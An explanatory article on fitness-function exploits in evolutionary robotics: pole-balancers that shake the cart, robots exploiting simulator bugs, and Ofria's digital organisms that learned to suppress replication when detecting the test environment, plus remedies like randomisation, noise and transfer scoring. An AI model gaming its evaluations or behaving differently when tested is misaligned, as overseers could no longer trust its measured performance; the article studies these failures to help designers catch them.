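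*Writing a Robogen Scenario*, a guide from the Swiss university EPFL to writing tests for evolved robots, also measures the worst-placed part. Its racing example measures the distance from the starting position to whichever part of the robot is nearest the start at the end of the run. The guide says this is to prevent a robot from getting a high score by falling forward.

None of these jumping scores measures the landing. *Acquisition of Jumping Behavior on the Artificial* (2011) deliberately left it out at first. It scored a single jump in a 2.5-second test by multiplying the height of the jump's highest point by the horizontal distance to that point, ignoring posture as well. These omissions matter when the goal is a series of jumps. When the model repeated a fixed jumping motion, its posture got worse with each jump, and once it overturned it couldn't get up.

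### Why the numbers looked like success

A creature that gets a tracked-block score of 70 without jumping looks the same in a table of results as one that jumped 70 cm.

Automated comparisons make this problem worse because they judge success by score alone. To compare search methods, Krčah set a winning score for each task and counted how many evaluations a method needed to reach it. He ran each configuration 30 times and counted a run as a failure if no creature reached the winning score within 30,000 evaluations. His new algorithm needed about half as many evaluations as a standard genetic algorithm. Counting evaluations is a sensible way to measure search speed, but this test would record a somersaulting pole as a success if it reached the winning score. Krčah's slides don't define the jumping score he used, so it is unclear whether any of the winners were poles.

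The size of the improvement was a warning sign. A 70 cm jump needs ten times the energy per kilogram of a 7 cm jump and a take-off speed of about 3.7 metres per second instead of 1.2. With similar muscles, a sudden tenfold gain is more likely to reflect a flaw in the measurement than better jumping. Lehman and colleagues advise practitioners to watch their simulated solutions regularly. Watching all 30,000 evaluations is impractical, but watching the 30 winners takes a few minutes. Recording a quantity not used in selection, such as how long the whole body is off the ground, would also take little computation. That time would be close to zero for a pole that turns over slowly.

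### Repairs that are exploited in turn

Krčah's tracked-block score passed the natural checks for a designer to make, since it gave the static tower nothing and still rewarded a jump. But a designer checks a new score against exploits already seen, while evolution can try it on any body the encoding can produce, including bodies that were useless under the old score. Turning upside down gained a tower nothing when fitness depended on its centre of gravity, but became the best move available once fitness depended on the foot.

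William Punch's physicists gave up after one such repair to their carbon model. Lehman and colleagues recount that Charles Ofria persisted longer. He studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time, and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. His system measured each new mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then rose. The test always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them.

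Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but rates still climbed, because organisms evolved to perform replication-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster in the normal environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors, so that an organism could no longer survive by passing a single test by luck.

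Not every repair leads to another exploit. *Emergent Morphology* penalised rapid head movement and collisions in its walking figures, and other parts of the body then tended to steady the head as well as move the figure along. A reward for holding the head higher produced more upright postures, together with a large kangaroo-like tail on which the figure balanced like a tripod. The tail was not requested, but the figures held their heads up and walked, if awkwardly.

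### The robot that walked on its elbows

The tail raises the question of when a surprising solution counts as an exploit. A six-legged robot built by Antoine Cully and colleagues is a harder case. In work published in 2015, they wanted the robot, once damaged, to find a new way of walking in under two minutes. They first used evolution in a simulator to collect a large repertoire of gaits, so that the damaged robot could try promising ones.

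They built the repertoire with an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate of each kind instead of only the best overall. The designer chooses some features of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid. Here the six features were the fractions of time that each foot touched the ground. With five levels per foot, for example, the grid would have 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The algorithm repeatedly takes a stored controller, alters it, tests it and finds the cell that matches its behaviour. It stores the new controller there if the cell is empty or holds a slower one. A slow gait that hardly uses one leg survives because it competes only with other gaits of the same kind.

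One cell required each of the six feet to touch the ground 0% of the time. The team thought no gait could fill it, but MAP-Elites found one. The video showed a robot that had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. The evaluation ignored the first few tenths of a second to measure the steady gait rather than the starting position, so any foot contact before the flip didn't count.

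This is arguably a loophole. Lehman and colleagues describe the grid as a map of gaits that use the legs in different proportions, and they say the surprising cell required walking without any legs. Foot contact is only a partial measure of leg use. It works while the robot is upright but fails when the robot turns over and walks on its elbows, which are part of its legs. If the intended behaviour was walking without legs, the elbow-walker is an exploit, much like a pole whose "lowest" block is at the top.

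Lehman and colleagues nevertheless place it among the unexpected but valid solutions, and the purpose of the repertoire supports them. It was meant to include many different ways to move so that some would still work after damage, and a gait that needs no feet could be useful to a robot with broken feet. That cell existed because the grid contained every combination of the six values, not because anyone had designed it to test for walking without feet.

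Lehman and colleagues are more critical of another MAP-Elites result in the same collection, which they say undermined the experimenters' intent. Researchers disabled the gripper on a robot arm and searched for controllers that would move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The algorithm found ways to strike the box so that it forced the gripper open and became wedged inside, and the arm could then carry it around. The box did move to many places, just as the elbow-walker did move without its feet. But the researchers had disabled the gripper to see what the arm could do without grasping, and the score didn't include that condition.

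Whether a candidate is an exploit therefore depends on requirements that may not be in the code. The somersaulting pole is an easy case because falling on one's head serves no ordinary purpose of jumping. The elbow-walker's status could change with the robot's job. If the robot carried a camera on its back, a gait that pressed the lens into the floor would be useless however fast it was.

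## Poles balanced by shaking the cart

In double pole balancing, a common benchmark for evolved controllers, a cart can keep two poles upright for the whole test by shaking constantly. But researchers had set the task to see whether a network could work out speeds that its sensors don't measure.

### Two poles and three sensors

The cart runs on a 4.8-metre track and carries two hinged poles, 1 metre and 10 centimetres long. Every 0.02 seconds of simulated time, a neural network receives sensor readings and pushes the cart left or right with a force of up to 10 newtons. The attempt ends if either pole leans more than 36 degrees from the vertical or the cart leaves the track. A single force can control both poles because their different lengths make them respond differently to the same push.

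In the easier version of the task, the network receives the cart's position and velocity and each pole's angle and angular velocity. The harder version leaves out the three velocities. If the long pole leans 2 degrees to the right, that reading alone doesn't show whether the pole is falling or coming back up, and the two cases call for different pushes. A network that stores the previous reading can distinguish them. If the lean was 1.9 degrees one step earlier, the pole is falling at 5 degrees per second. Researchers therefore expected the harder task to require a recurrent network, in which the neurons' outputs feed back into the network at the next step and act as short-term memory.

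The standard score is the number of time steps for which both poles stay up, much like the survival bonuses for some learned walkers. Experimenters usually count the task as solved at 100,000 steps, or about 33 minutes. They had already closed one loophole by requiring the network to always push with at least 0.04 newtons, so it can't keep perfectly vertical poles in place by doing nothing (Gomez, Schmidhuber and Miikkulainen, 2008).

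### Why shaking needs no memory

*Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) describes an exploit in which the network keeps the poles wiggling in the air by moving the cart quickly back and forth, without needing to compute the missing velocities.

A simplified model of the long pole shows how this can work. Let θ be the pole's lean in radians and a the cart's acceleration towards the side on which the pole leans. For small leans and no friction, the pole's angular acceleration is

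θ̈ = 1.5 × (9.8θ − a).

Suppose the network pushes in proportion to the lean, so that a = kθ, which requires only the current reading. If k is greater than 9.8, the equation becomes θ̈ = −1.5(k − 9.8)θ, which also describes a weight on a spring. The pole swings back and forth through the vertical, and its swings neither grow nor shrink. To make them shrink, the push must also include a part proportional to the pole's velocity, which acts as a brake. In this model, a network without memory can keep the pole up but can never bring it to rest. Adding the second pole and the cart's position makes the calculation longer but doesn't change that conclusion.

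In the actual simulations the force changes only every 0.02 seconds. This slight delay tends to make the swings grow, so a network that shakes the cart for half an hour must also limit them somehow.

### A score for stillness

Gruau, Whitley and Pyeatt (1996), in *A Comparison between Cellular Encoding and Direct Encoding for Genetic Neural Networks*, introduced a score that penalises shaking. Stanley and Miikkulainen give it as

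F = 0.1 f₁ + 0.9 f₂

f₁ = t / 1000

f₂ = 0 if t < 100; otherwise 0.75 / Σ(|x| + |ẋ| + |θ₁| + |θ̇₁|).

Here t is the number of steps, out of 1,000, for which the poles stay up. The sum adds the absolute values of four quantities over the last 100 of those steps: the cart's distance from the centre of the track (x), its velocity (ẋ), the long pole's angle (θ₁) and its angular velocity (θ̇₁). Igel (2003), in *Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning Using Evolution Strategies*, prints the short pole's angular velocity where this formula has the long pole's angle. This may be a misprint, since he presents the score as the one used in the earlier work.

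A cart that shakes five times a second with a peak force of 10 newtons moves about a centimetre each way. Measured in metres, radians and seconds, the four quantities add up to about 0.5 per step. Over 100 steps the sum is about 50, so f₂ is about 0.75 / 50 = 0.015. If the poles stay up for all 1,000 steps, the total fitness is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.015, or about 0.11.

A calm controller might average 0.01 per step. For example, the cart could be 2.5 millimetres from the centre and moving at 2.5 millimetres per second, with the pole leaning by 0.14 degrees and turning at 0.14 degrees per second. The controller's sum would be 1, so f₂ would be 0.75 and the total about 0.78. Both controllers would get 1,000 under the standard score.

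The table adds two more controllers.

| Controller | Steps upright | Average sum per step | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakes throughout | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.114 |
| Calm, near the centre | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.775 |
| Motionless, half a metre from the centre | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.114 |
| Almost still, then drops the short pole | 300 | 0.05 | 0.165 |

The motionless controller has solved the problem the score was meant to test, but it scores no higher than the shaker because distance from the centre counts as much as movement. The last controller fails after 6 seconds but still outscores the shaker, because survival makes up only a tenth of the score. The short pole doesn't appear in the sum at all. This ranking may help the search, since a nearly still controller could be a better starting point for improvement than a shaker. But the score alone can't show whether a controller balances the poles,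 and experimenters test that separately.

### What the last 100 steps can detect

The long pole starts with a lean of 1 to 4.5 degrees, depending on the study, so every controller has to move the cart at first. Penalising movement throughout the test would also penalise this recovery. Measuring only the last 2 seconds of a 20-second test gives the controller time to recover and then shows whether the motion has died down. Sims had given more weight to the end of the test for the opposite purpose, to favour swimmers that were still moving.

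A controller that shakes the cart gains little by waiting until the last 2 seconds to stop, whereas a tower could in principle beat late weighting by delaying its fall. In the simplified model, any lean left in the long pole when the cart stopped would grow more than a thousandfold in 2 seconds, and the short pole would fall even sooner. To stay still for the whole window, the controller has to bring the poles almost to rest and keep correcting them, which is what the designers wanted it to learn.

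The window ends at step 1,000, and small swings might slowly build up again after that. It also covers only one starting position. Gruau and his colleagues added separate tests for longer runs and for other starting positions, and a network had to pass both to count as a solution.

### How much harder the calmer task is

*Optimal Neuron Selection* (2015) notes that a significant number of researchers had regularly used the stillness score for the two-pole problem. Gomez and colleagues ran several methods under both scores and counted how many evaluations each needed to find a network that could balance the poles for 100,000 steps. *Neuroevolution strategies for episodic reinforcement learning* (Heidrich-Meisner and Igel, 2009) later added to the comparison a version of CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that perturbs a network's weights at random and learns which combinations of changes tend to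 help. All figures are averages over 50 runs.

| Method | Evaluations, standard score | Evaluations, stillness score |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing of weights | 415,209 | 1,232,296 |
| SANE (evolves single neurons and plans for combining them) | 262,700 | 451,612 |
| Conventional evolution of whole networks | 76,906 | 87,623 |
| ESP (evolves a separate population for each neuron) | 7,374 | 26,342 |
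| CoSyNE (evolves a separate population for each weight) | 1,249 | 3,416 |
| CMA-ES, 2009 version | 860 | 1,141 |

Every method needed more evaluations under the stillness score, from 1.1 times as many for conventional evolution to 3.6 times as many for ESP. The CMA-ES medians were almost equal, at 735 and 750, so a few long runs probably explain most of the difference between its averages.

Gomez and colleagues also list 3,521 evaluations for an older version of CMA-ES under the standard score. That figure seems to be in the wrong column. Igel reports the same figure for runs under the stillness score, where it is the number of evaluations before a network first balanced the poles for 1,000 steps.

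Neither study reports how many of the solutions in the standard column balanced the poles by shaking the cart. Some may have, because both studies used the same final test under both scores, and a network that shook the cart for 100,000 steps would pass it. The extra evaluations also can't all be attributed to the need for memory, because the stillness score also requires the cart to stay near the centre.

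Calm balancing doesn't seem to require a large network. *DXNN Platform* (2010), which evolved both the structure and the weights of its networks, found solutions with two or three neurons under both scores. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel got their best results under both scores with one hidden neuron and one output neuron. They concluded that pole-balancing problems are too simple in this respect, and that reinforcement learning needed more ambitious benchmarks.

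### Starting from 625 other positions

A network can balance the poles calmly from one starting position and drop them from another, so experimenters test it from 625 starting states. These are all the combinations of five values each for the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the long pole's angle and the long pole's angular velocity. In Igel's version, the cart starts up to 1.94 metres from the centre and moves at up to 1.2 metres per second, while the long pole leans by up to 3.2 degrees. The short pole always starts upright and still. The network must keep both poles up for 1,000 steps from at least 200 of these starts.

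Stanley and Miikkulainen compared three methods that had to both pass this test and balance the poles for 100,000 steps. Their own method, NEAT, starts with minimal networks and adds neurons and connections by mutation.

| Method | Evaluations | Successful starts out of 625 |
|---|---|---|
| Cellular encoding (Gruau and colleagues) | 840,000 | 300 |
| ESP | 169,466 | 289 |
| NEAT | 33,184 | 286 |

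NEAT was about 25 times faster than cellular encoding, although Gomez and colleagues point out that the cellular encoding figure comes from a single run. The three methods didn't differ significantly in how many starting positions their solutions could handle, and on average the solutions failed from more than half of them. Some positions are probably impossible for any controller. A cart that starts 1.94 metres from the centre and moves outwards at 1.2 metres per second reaches the end of the track in under 0.4 seconds unless it brakes, and braking tips the poles outwards.

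In Igel's first experiments, networks had to balance the poles from new starting positions to pass the final test, but the score did not measure this. Many runs ended without a solution, and in most of these CMA-ES had found networks that could balance the poles for 100,000 steps from the usual start but not from new positions. Once a network was calm for 1,000 steps from the usual start, the score did not reward any ability to cope with other starts. CMA-ES makes smaller mutations as it converges, so it ended up searching among networks similar to one that generalised badly. One typical failed run took about 9,000 evaluations to find a network that lasted 100,000 steps, then continued to 100,000 evaluations without finding one that passed both tests.

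Igel kept the score unchanged and set a minimum size for the mutations. With three hidden neurons, all 50 runs succeeded, after an average of 6,061 evaluations. With nine hidden neurons, 3 of the 50 runs still failed, and with eleven, 7 did. This is a process helper in Doncieux and Mouret's sense, because it keeps the search producing different networks until one happens to pass. The solutions succeeded from an average of 226 to 250 starting states, depending on network size, fewer than with the three earlier methods. Igel attributes this to the fact that the search did not directly select for passing more than the required 200.

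A designer can instead put varied starts into the score. *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions* (2017) gave each controller several trials with random starting states, and varied the slope of the track and the friction under the cart. Its score was the share of time steps balanced, averaged over the trials, so a controller that could handle only one start would do badly. But this score has no term for stillness, so a controller that kept the poles up from every start by shaking the cart would get full marks. The score in *Learning and evolution* (2023), which also uses the share of time balanced, has no such term either.

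## High scores from simulator faults and predictable tests

A cart that shakes constantly keeps its simulated poles up, and a real cart might do the same. Other evolved candidates score highly by exploiting simulated physics that no real body could use, or a pattern that exists only in the test. Changing the fitness function usually helps little in these cases, because the fault is in the simulator or the test. Karl Sims's swimmers and jumpers are early examples of candidates that exploited false physics.

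### How swimmers gained free energy

A physics simulator calculates a body's motion in short time steps. At each step, it works out the forces and uses them to update the velocity and position of every part. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims's simulator first used the Euler method, the simplest available, which treats the forces and velocities at the start of a step as constant throughout it.

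Suppose a 1-kilogram weight moves without friction on a spring that pulls it back with 1 newton for every metre of stretch. If x is its position, v its velocity and h the length of a time step, the Euler method calculates

new x = x + h × v

new v = v − h × x.

The weight's energy is (x² + v²) / 2, which should never change. In the table, the weight starts at rest, 1 metre out, and each step is half a second.

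| Step | Position (m) | Velocity (m/s) | Energy (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −1.00 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −1.38 | 0.98 |
| 4 | −0.44 | −1.50 | 1.22 |

Every step adds 25% to the energy, so after 2 seconds the weight has almost two and a half times its initial energy. The spring's pull weakens as the weight moves inwards and grows as it moves outwards, but the method applies the pull from the start of each step throughout that step. The applied pull is therefore too strong on the way in and too weak on the way out, and both errors add energy.

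For a spring with angular frequency ω (2π times the number of swings per second), each step of the Euler method multiplies the energy by 1 + h²ω², where h is the step length. With a step of 0.001 seconds, a part that swings once per second gains about 4% in energy over one second, while a part that swings ten times per second multiplies its energy by about 51. This is consistent with Lehman and colleagues' report that the Euler method worked well for typical motion but could accumulate errors in faster motion. They report that some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

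The water resistance may also explain why the parts were small. If drag slows a part of mass m and velocity v with a force c × v, the Euler method multiplies v by 1 − hc/m at each time step of length h. Real drag only slows things down, but if hc/m is greater than 2, the simulated drag reverses the part's direction and increases its speed at every step. Halving each dimension of a block divides its surface area by four and its mass by eight. If c is proportional to surface area, c/m doubles, so small parts reach the limit first. Lehman and colleagues don't say which error the swimmers used, so this is only a possible explanation.

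Sims patched the simulator. His published system used a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method, which samples the forces at several points within each step, and took one to five steps per thirtieth of a second. The classical fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, a close relative, would change the energy in the table by about 0.02% per step. The patch seems to have worked, since the swimmers that evolved afterwards used paddles, flippers and snake-like waves.

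### Collisions that launch a body

Sims's jumpers exploited an error in the collision code that threw a creature into the air if it knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way. Sims had to fix the code, because no change to the jumping score would have excluded this. The creature's whole body left the simulated ground and its centre of gravity rose, so even the smaller of those two measurements would have been high.

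Lehman and colleagues don't describe the faulty code, but collision code often creates energy in a simple way. Many simulators push overlapping parts away from each other with a spring-like force. A spring of stiffness k compressed by a distance d releases energy of kd² / 2. In a real collision, the parts lose that much kinetic energy as they press together. If simulated parts jump into an overlap between time steps, they gain the energy without having lost it first. Sims's published system limited this gain by shortening the time step whenever a new overlap would have exceeded a tolerance.

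Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots made of cells. To save computation, their simulator estimated the time step each robot needed. It treated robots with more cells as less stable and gave them shorter steps. Evolution then produced robots with only a few cells, which got long steps and were simulated less accurately. During a long step, the bottom cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator corrected this with an upward force that made the robot bounce, and the cycle repeated, so the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

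A longer simulation step can give a cell more energy when it sinks into the ground. A cell moving down at 1 metre per second can sink 1 millimetre in a step of 0.001 seconds and 10 millimetres in a step of 0.01 seconds. If the correcting force acts like a spring, the deeper cell receives a hundred times as much energy.

Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground to absorb some of the bounce, raised the minimum size of a robot, and adjusted the time-step calculation to reduce sinking. Lehman and colleagues say the changes were meant to make the results more realistic, but they don't report how many robots vibrated before and after.

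Taylor and Massey ran into a cruder version of the problem when they rebuilt Sims's system with a commercial physics engine. Some creatures moved so forcefully that the engine couldn't keep their joints together with time steps of 0.05 seconds. It calculated the wrong velocities, so body parts flew off in random directions. Shorter steps would have made the simulation more stable but slower. Instead, they counted the engine's warnings for each creature and stopped the test when there were too many, or when speeds showed that the body had already flown apart. Newer software was more stable, but every engine they tried had weaknesses.

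They also mention Thomas Ray, who used the same engine and chose parents by eye. Ray deliberately kept some creatures whose parts flew apart and came back together, and didn't see them as exploits, because he cared more about attractive movement than about real physics.

### A brake that scored well by overflowing

In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake planes landing on an aircraft carrier. A landing plane hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums to stop the plane quickly but smoothly. Solutions scored higher when they put less mechanical stress on the plane, hook, cable and pilot. The search produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers, although Feldt had expected it to take many generations.

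The sudden success made Feldt suspicious. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he examined the simulator. Some programs produced a force too large for the computer to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero. A 16-bit counter, for example, holds values from 0 to 65,535, so adding 1 to 65,535 returns it to 0. Feldt's simulation could therefore treat a force that would have wrecked the plane as zero and calculate no stress.

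Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, although rolling over is more typical of whole-number arithmetic. They also don't explain how a plane with no braking force could count as stopped. Perhaps the false zero was used only in the stress calculation. They give no repair for this case. An obvious repair is to check the size of the force before storing it and give the worst score to any program whose force exceeds the limit. The fault led Feldt to propose using evolution to search for bugs in software.

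Programs other than physics simulators have similar weak points. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 student competition in a form of tic-tac-toe played on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by immediately choosing a square extremely far away. Its opponents ran out of memory when they expanded their stored boards to include that square, so they crashed and lost. In the video game *NERO*, evolving robots learned a wiggle that carried them up vertical walls. The developers traced this to a little-known bug in the game engine. After they fixed it, the robots walked around the walls instead.

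### Food and poison in a fixed order

A test can be predictable even when the simulator calculates everything correctly. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune studied catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge when it learns something new. Their simulated agents met the same objects several times and received a reward or punishment for eating them. The researchers randomly changed which objects were edible in each generation, so evolution couldn't build the answers into a network and each agent had to learn them during its life.

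The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs, including information about the object in front of them. The test always alternated food and poison, so a network could eat every second item by reversing its response after each reward, without learning anything about the objects.

Ellefsen and his colleagues solved this by randomising the order, which Lehman and colleagues call an easy fix. The method of randomising can matter, though, because shuffling a fixed set of items can leave a weak pattern, especially in a short test. If each item is food or poison with equal probability, regardless of what came before, reversing the last answer is right half the time. If the program instead shuffles two foods and two poisons, two of the three items left after a food are poison, so reversing is right two times out of three on the second item. With ten of each, the figure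 falls to 10 out of 19, or about 53%.

Charles Ofria was trying to keep his digital organisms' replication rates level so that he could study their resistance to harmful mutations separately. Randomising his test was not enough, because organisms that performed a task only some of the time could still pass it.

Repeating the test would have helped only partly. An organism that performs a task half the time has about a 0.1% chance of passing ten independent tests. One that performs it a tenth of the time still has about a 35% chance, although it gains less from the task. His final repair avoided this weakness by tracking replication along each line of descent.

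### The limits of patching

Patching worked for Sims and for Cheney's team, and Lehman and colleagues report no return of either fault. But designers can patch only the faults someone has noticed. Most of the faults above were easy to notice because they produced grasshopper-like leaps or perfect scores in the first few generations. A walking robot that gained only a tenth of its speed from a contact error would probably look normal on video.

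Sims warned in 1994 that evolving creatures would inevitably find any bug that leaked energy, and even rounding errors. He added that evolution was an amusing but lazy way to debug a simulator, and not necessarily the most practical one.

A bug-free simulator can also be wrong, because it leaves things out. Researchers call the resulting difference between performance in simulation and on a real machine the reality gap. Testing every candidate on a real robot would avoid this gap, but it is slow. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, mentions an experiment that took 65 hours to evolve collision-free driving on a Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, at 39 minutes for each of 100 generations. Batteries also run down, robots break, and something has to return the robot to its starting position after each test.

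### Jakobi's minimal simulations

Adding noise to a simulator is an old remedy. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey built a simulation of the Khepera robot from measurements of the real one, evolved controllers under different levels of noise, and then tested them on the robot itself. By 1997, Jakobi thought the usual advice, to add the right amount of noise to a carefully checked simulation, was too vague to follow.

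Jakobi divided a simulation into two parts. The base set contains the interactions between robot and environment that the designer chooses to model properly, such as how infrared sensors respond to nearby objects. Everything else a controller could come to depend on is an implementation aspect, an arbitrary detail the program needs to run. For example, a designer may know only that a sensor pointed in a certain direction returns a value between 0 and 13. The program still has to return a specific value, and if it always returns 7, a controller can evolve to rely on the 7, which has no basis in reality.

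Jakobi's remedy is to vary every implementation aspect randomly between trials and average the score over several trials. Suppose controller A relies on the 7 and scores 100 when it appears and 20 when it doesn't, while controller B uses only the base set and always scores 80. In a fixed simulation where the 7 always appears, A wins. If the 7 appears in half the trials, A averages 60 and B wins. If it appears in more than three-quarters of them, A wins again, so the designer has to vary the detail widely enough for B to score higher.

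A controller that relies only on the base set can still fail, because no designer can model even those interactions perfectly. Jakobi therefore adds a second condition, that the controller must tolerate modelling errors in the base set. He suggests that controllers that constantly correct themselves tend to tolerate such errors. He argues that a controller that meets both conditions should work on the real robot, however crude the rest of the simulation is.

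He tested the idea with two very simple simulations based on look-up tables. In one, controllers for the Khepera robot evolved to perform a memory task. In the other, controllers for a robot suspended from a gantry evolved to tell a triangle from a square and steer towards the triangle. In both cases, controllers that scored reliably in simulation also worked robustly on the real robots, and those for the gantry robot did so under very noisy conditions. The same approach later produced a controller that made a sixteen-motor walking robot avoid objects and back away when its bumpers hit something.

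These are real successes, but the designer has to know what to randomise, and Jakobi calls finding the implementation aspects the hardest part. Random variation also does little against an error that is always in the same direction. If Sims had kept the Euler method and picked a random time step for each trial, fast twitching would still have gained energy every time, because 1 + h²ω² is greater than 1 for any step. The same change would have worked better on Cheney's soft robots, because the time step would no longer have depended on the number of cells, so a robot could not have lengthened it by shrinking.

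Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, object that Jakobi gave no general method for choosing what to vary and by how much, so each new task takes a lot of experimentation. They doubt that anyone would know where to add noise for legged robots. The sixteen-motor walker shows that it is possible, but it is only one case. Nearly a decade later, Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, regard variable conditions as necessary for crossing the reality gap, but say that the field still lacks methods for choosing suitable ranges for a robot's starting state and sensor noise.

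### Scoring how well a gait transfers

Mouret and colleagues use a few tests on a real robot to learn which simulated behaviours to trust. Their robot had four legs and eight motors. Its gait depended on two numbers, one that set the angles around which the motors swung and one that set how far they swung. The score was the distance the robot covered in 10 seconds.

Over ten runs, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in simulation but only 411 on the real robot. The standard deviation was 55 millimetres in simulation and 425 in reality, so performance on the robot was largely unpredictable. Mouret and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the contact model, which handled slipping feet badly, and to unstable gaits, in which small errors grow quickly.

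Because the gait had only two parameters, the researchers could map almost every possibility, using 5,500 tests on the real robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks, whereas the real one seemed to have only one that mattered. But many gaits covered more than 900 millimetres both in simulation and on the real robot, about as far as gaits tuned by hand. The simulator was accurate for some gaits and badly wrong for others, and nothing in the search favoured those it simulated accurately.

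Transfer scoring supplies that reason. The method works as follows:

- The program tests each gait in simulation and records three features: the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and its final heading.
- Every 20 generations, the researchers run one gait on the real robot, choosing the one that differs most from the rest of the population. They compare its path with the simulated path.
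- The program estimates how well each untested gait would transfer from the results of tested gaits with similar features.
- Selection favours both distance in simulation and estimated transfer. At the end, the researchers take the fastest gait whose estimate is above a chosen threshold.

The estimate is a weighted average of the tested gaits' transfer scores, in which gaits more similar to the untested one count more. Suppose an untested gait is 1 unit away from a tested gait with a transfer score of 0.9, and 2 units from another with a score of 0.3. If the weights are one over the squared distance, they are 1 and 0.25, and the estimate is (0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3) / 1.25 = 0.78.

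The method used about ten tests on the real robot. *Crossing the Reality Gap* compares it with several alternatives, each with at least ten runs. These included evolving directly on the robot with 20 tests, evolving in simulation and then adjusting the gait over 10 steps on the robot, and using real tests to predict the distance itself. Transfer scoring gave the longest real distances, by a statistically significant margin. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that its gaits covered 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 in reality. The real robot therefore covered about 92% of the simulated distance, compared with 32% for the gaits evolved only in simulation.

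The search favoured predictable gaits, which were somewhat slower than the best available. The best gait covered about 1.5 metres both in simulation and in reality. The loss of speed was worthwhile for the quadruped, because the gaits evolved only in simulation covered less than half a metre.

Unlike patching and noise, transfer scoring doesn't require anyone to know what the fault is. Mouret and colleagues note that robots in many simulators jump unrealistically when they hit the ground. From a few tests on a real robot, the program could learn to predict that any gait in which the robot's centre rises too high will transfer poorly. If anyone had built one of Cheney's vibrating robots, it would probably have failed such a test too.

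But the transfer estimate is also a partial measure, based on about ten tests. A gait unlike any of those tested can wrongly receive a high estimate, and selection would then favour it. Testing the most unusual gait at intervals reduces this risk, but the final choice still needs a test on the robot. Mouret and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was also easy, with two parameters and many good solutions. They report similar results in a second experiment, based on a T-shaped maze. According to *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot*, other researchers have applied the method to walking in a humanoid, and Koos and Mouret have applied it to a damaged six-legged robot.

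The method is harder to use when bodies evolve as well, since every real test would require a new robot. In 2000, Lipson and Pollack instead restricted what the simulator could represent. They evolved crawling robots made of bars and motors, then 3D-printed the bodies. As Taylor and Massey explain, the simulation treated the robot as balanced and at rest in every frame. This is accurate enough for slow crawling, but it leaves out the momentum needed for a bounce or a somersault. Such a simulator therefore can't evolve a robot that runs or jumps. The printed robots moved in much the same way as the simulated ones, though not at exactly the same speeds or distances. The International Society for Artificial Life describes progress on the reality gap since then, including the 2020 xenobots project, which designed small bodies in simulation and built them from living cells.

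A successful transfer to hardware doesn't show that the fitness function rewarded all of the intended behaviour. A tall robot that leans over and falls would do much the same on a real floor as in a good simulator. It would get a high transfer score, but its designer would still need to add a settling phase or change the test in some other way.

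## Premature convergence in mazes, two-legged walkers and evolving bodies

Even with an accurate simulator, search can settle on a poor solution although a better one would score higher. This happened in many of Taylor and Massey's runs, where one-push swimmers took over. Researchers have also studied this kind of failure in simulated mazes, two-legged walkers and robots whose bodies and controllers evolve together.

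### How one creature takes over

Sims typically bred 300 creatures at a time and kept the best fifth. On average, each of the 60 survivors accounted for five creatures in the next generation, itself and four offspring. If the best creature and its descendants produce only exact copies, the number of copies grows from 1 to 5, then 25, then 125. Those 125 copies fill all 60 survivor places, so the fourth generation consists entirely of copies. Sims's runs lasted 50 to 100 generations, so a single early winner could in principle supply the design for almost the whole run.

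Real offspring differ from their parents, and mutation ruins many of them. If only half the offspring keep the high score, each high scorer leaves three high scorers in the next generation instead of five, and their number grows from 1 to 3, 9, 27 and 81. Every creature in the fifth generation then descends from the first high scorer. If only one offspring in twenty keeps the score, the number of high scorers grows by 20% per generation and the takeover takes about 24 generations.

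Mating can also delay a takeover, because a cross between a tower and a walker may neither fall far nor walk. But once most creatures are related, mating mostly exchanges parts that are already alike, and new designs come only from mutation.

Another common scheme, tournament selection, fills each place in the next generation by drawing s candidates at random and copying the best of them. The copy comes from an inferior candidate only if all s draws miss the best one. If a fraction q of the population is inferior, the fraction in the next generation is therefore about q^s, and after t generations it is q raised to the power s^t. Starting with one best candidate among n and setting the final fraction to 1/n gives the takeover time

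t ≈ (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s.

David Goldberg and Kalyanmoy Deb published this standard result in 1991. For 300 candidates, it gives a takeover time of about 11 generations with tournaments of two and fewer than 5 with tournaments of five. Even with 3,000 candidates, takeover lasts only about 15 generations with tournaments of two. The formula covers only selection, not mutation or mating.

### Telling a stalled search from an exploit

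A fast takeover does no harm if the winner can evolve into a good solution. If the run ends with a population of similar, disappointing creatures, the designer can sometimes find the cause by building the intended solution by hand and scoring it.

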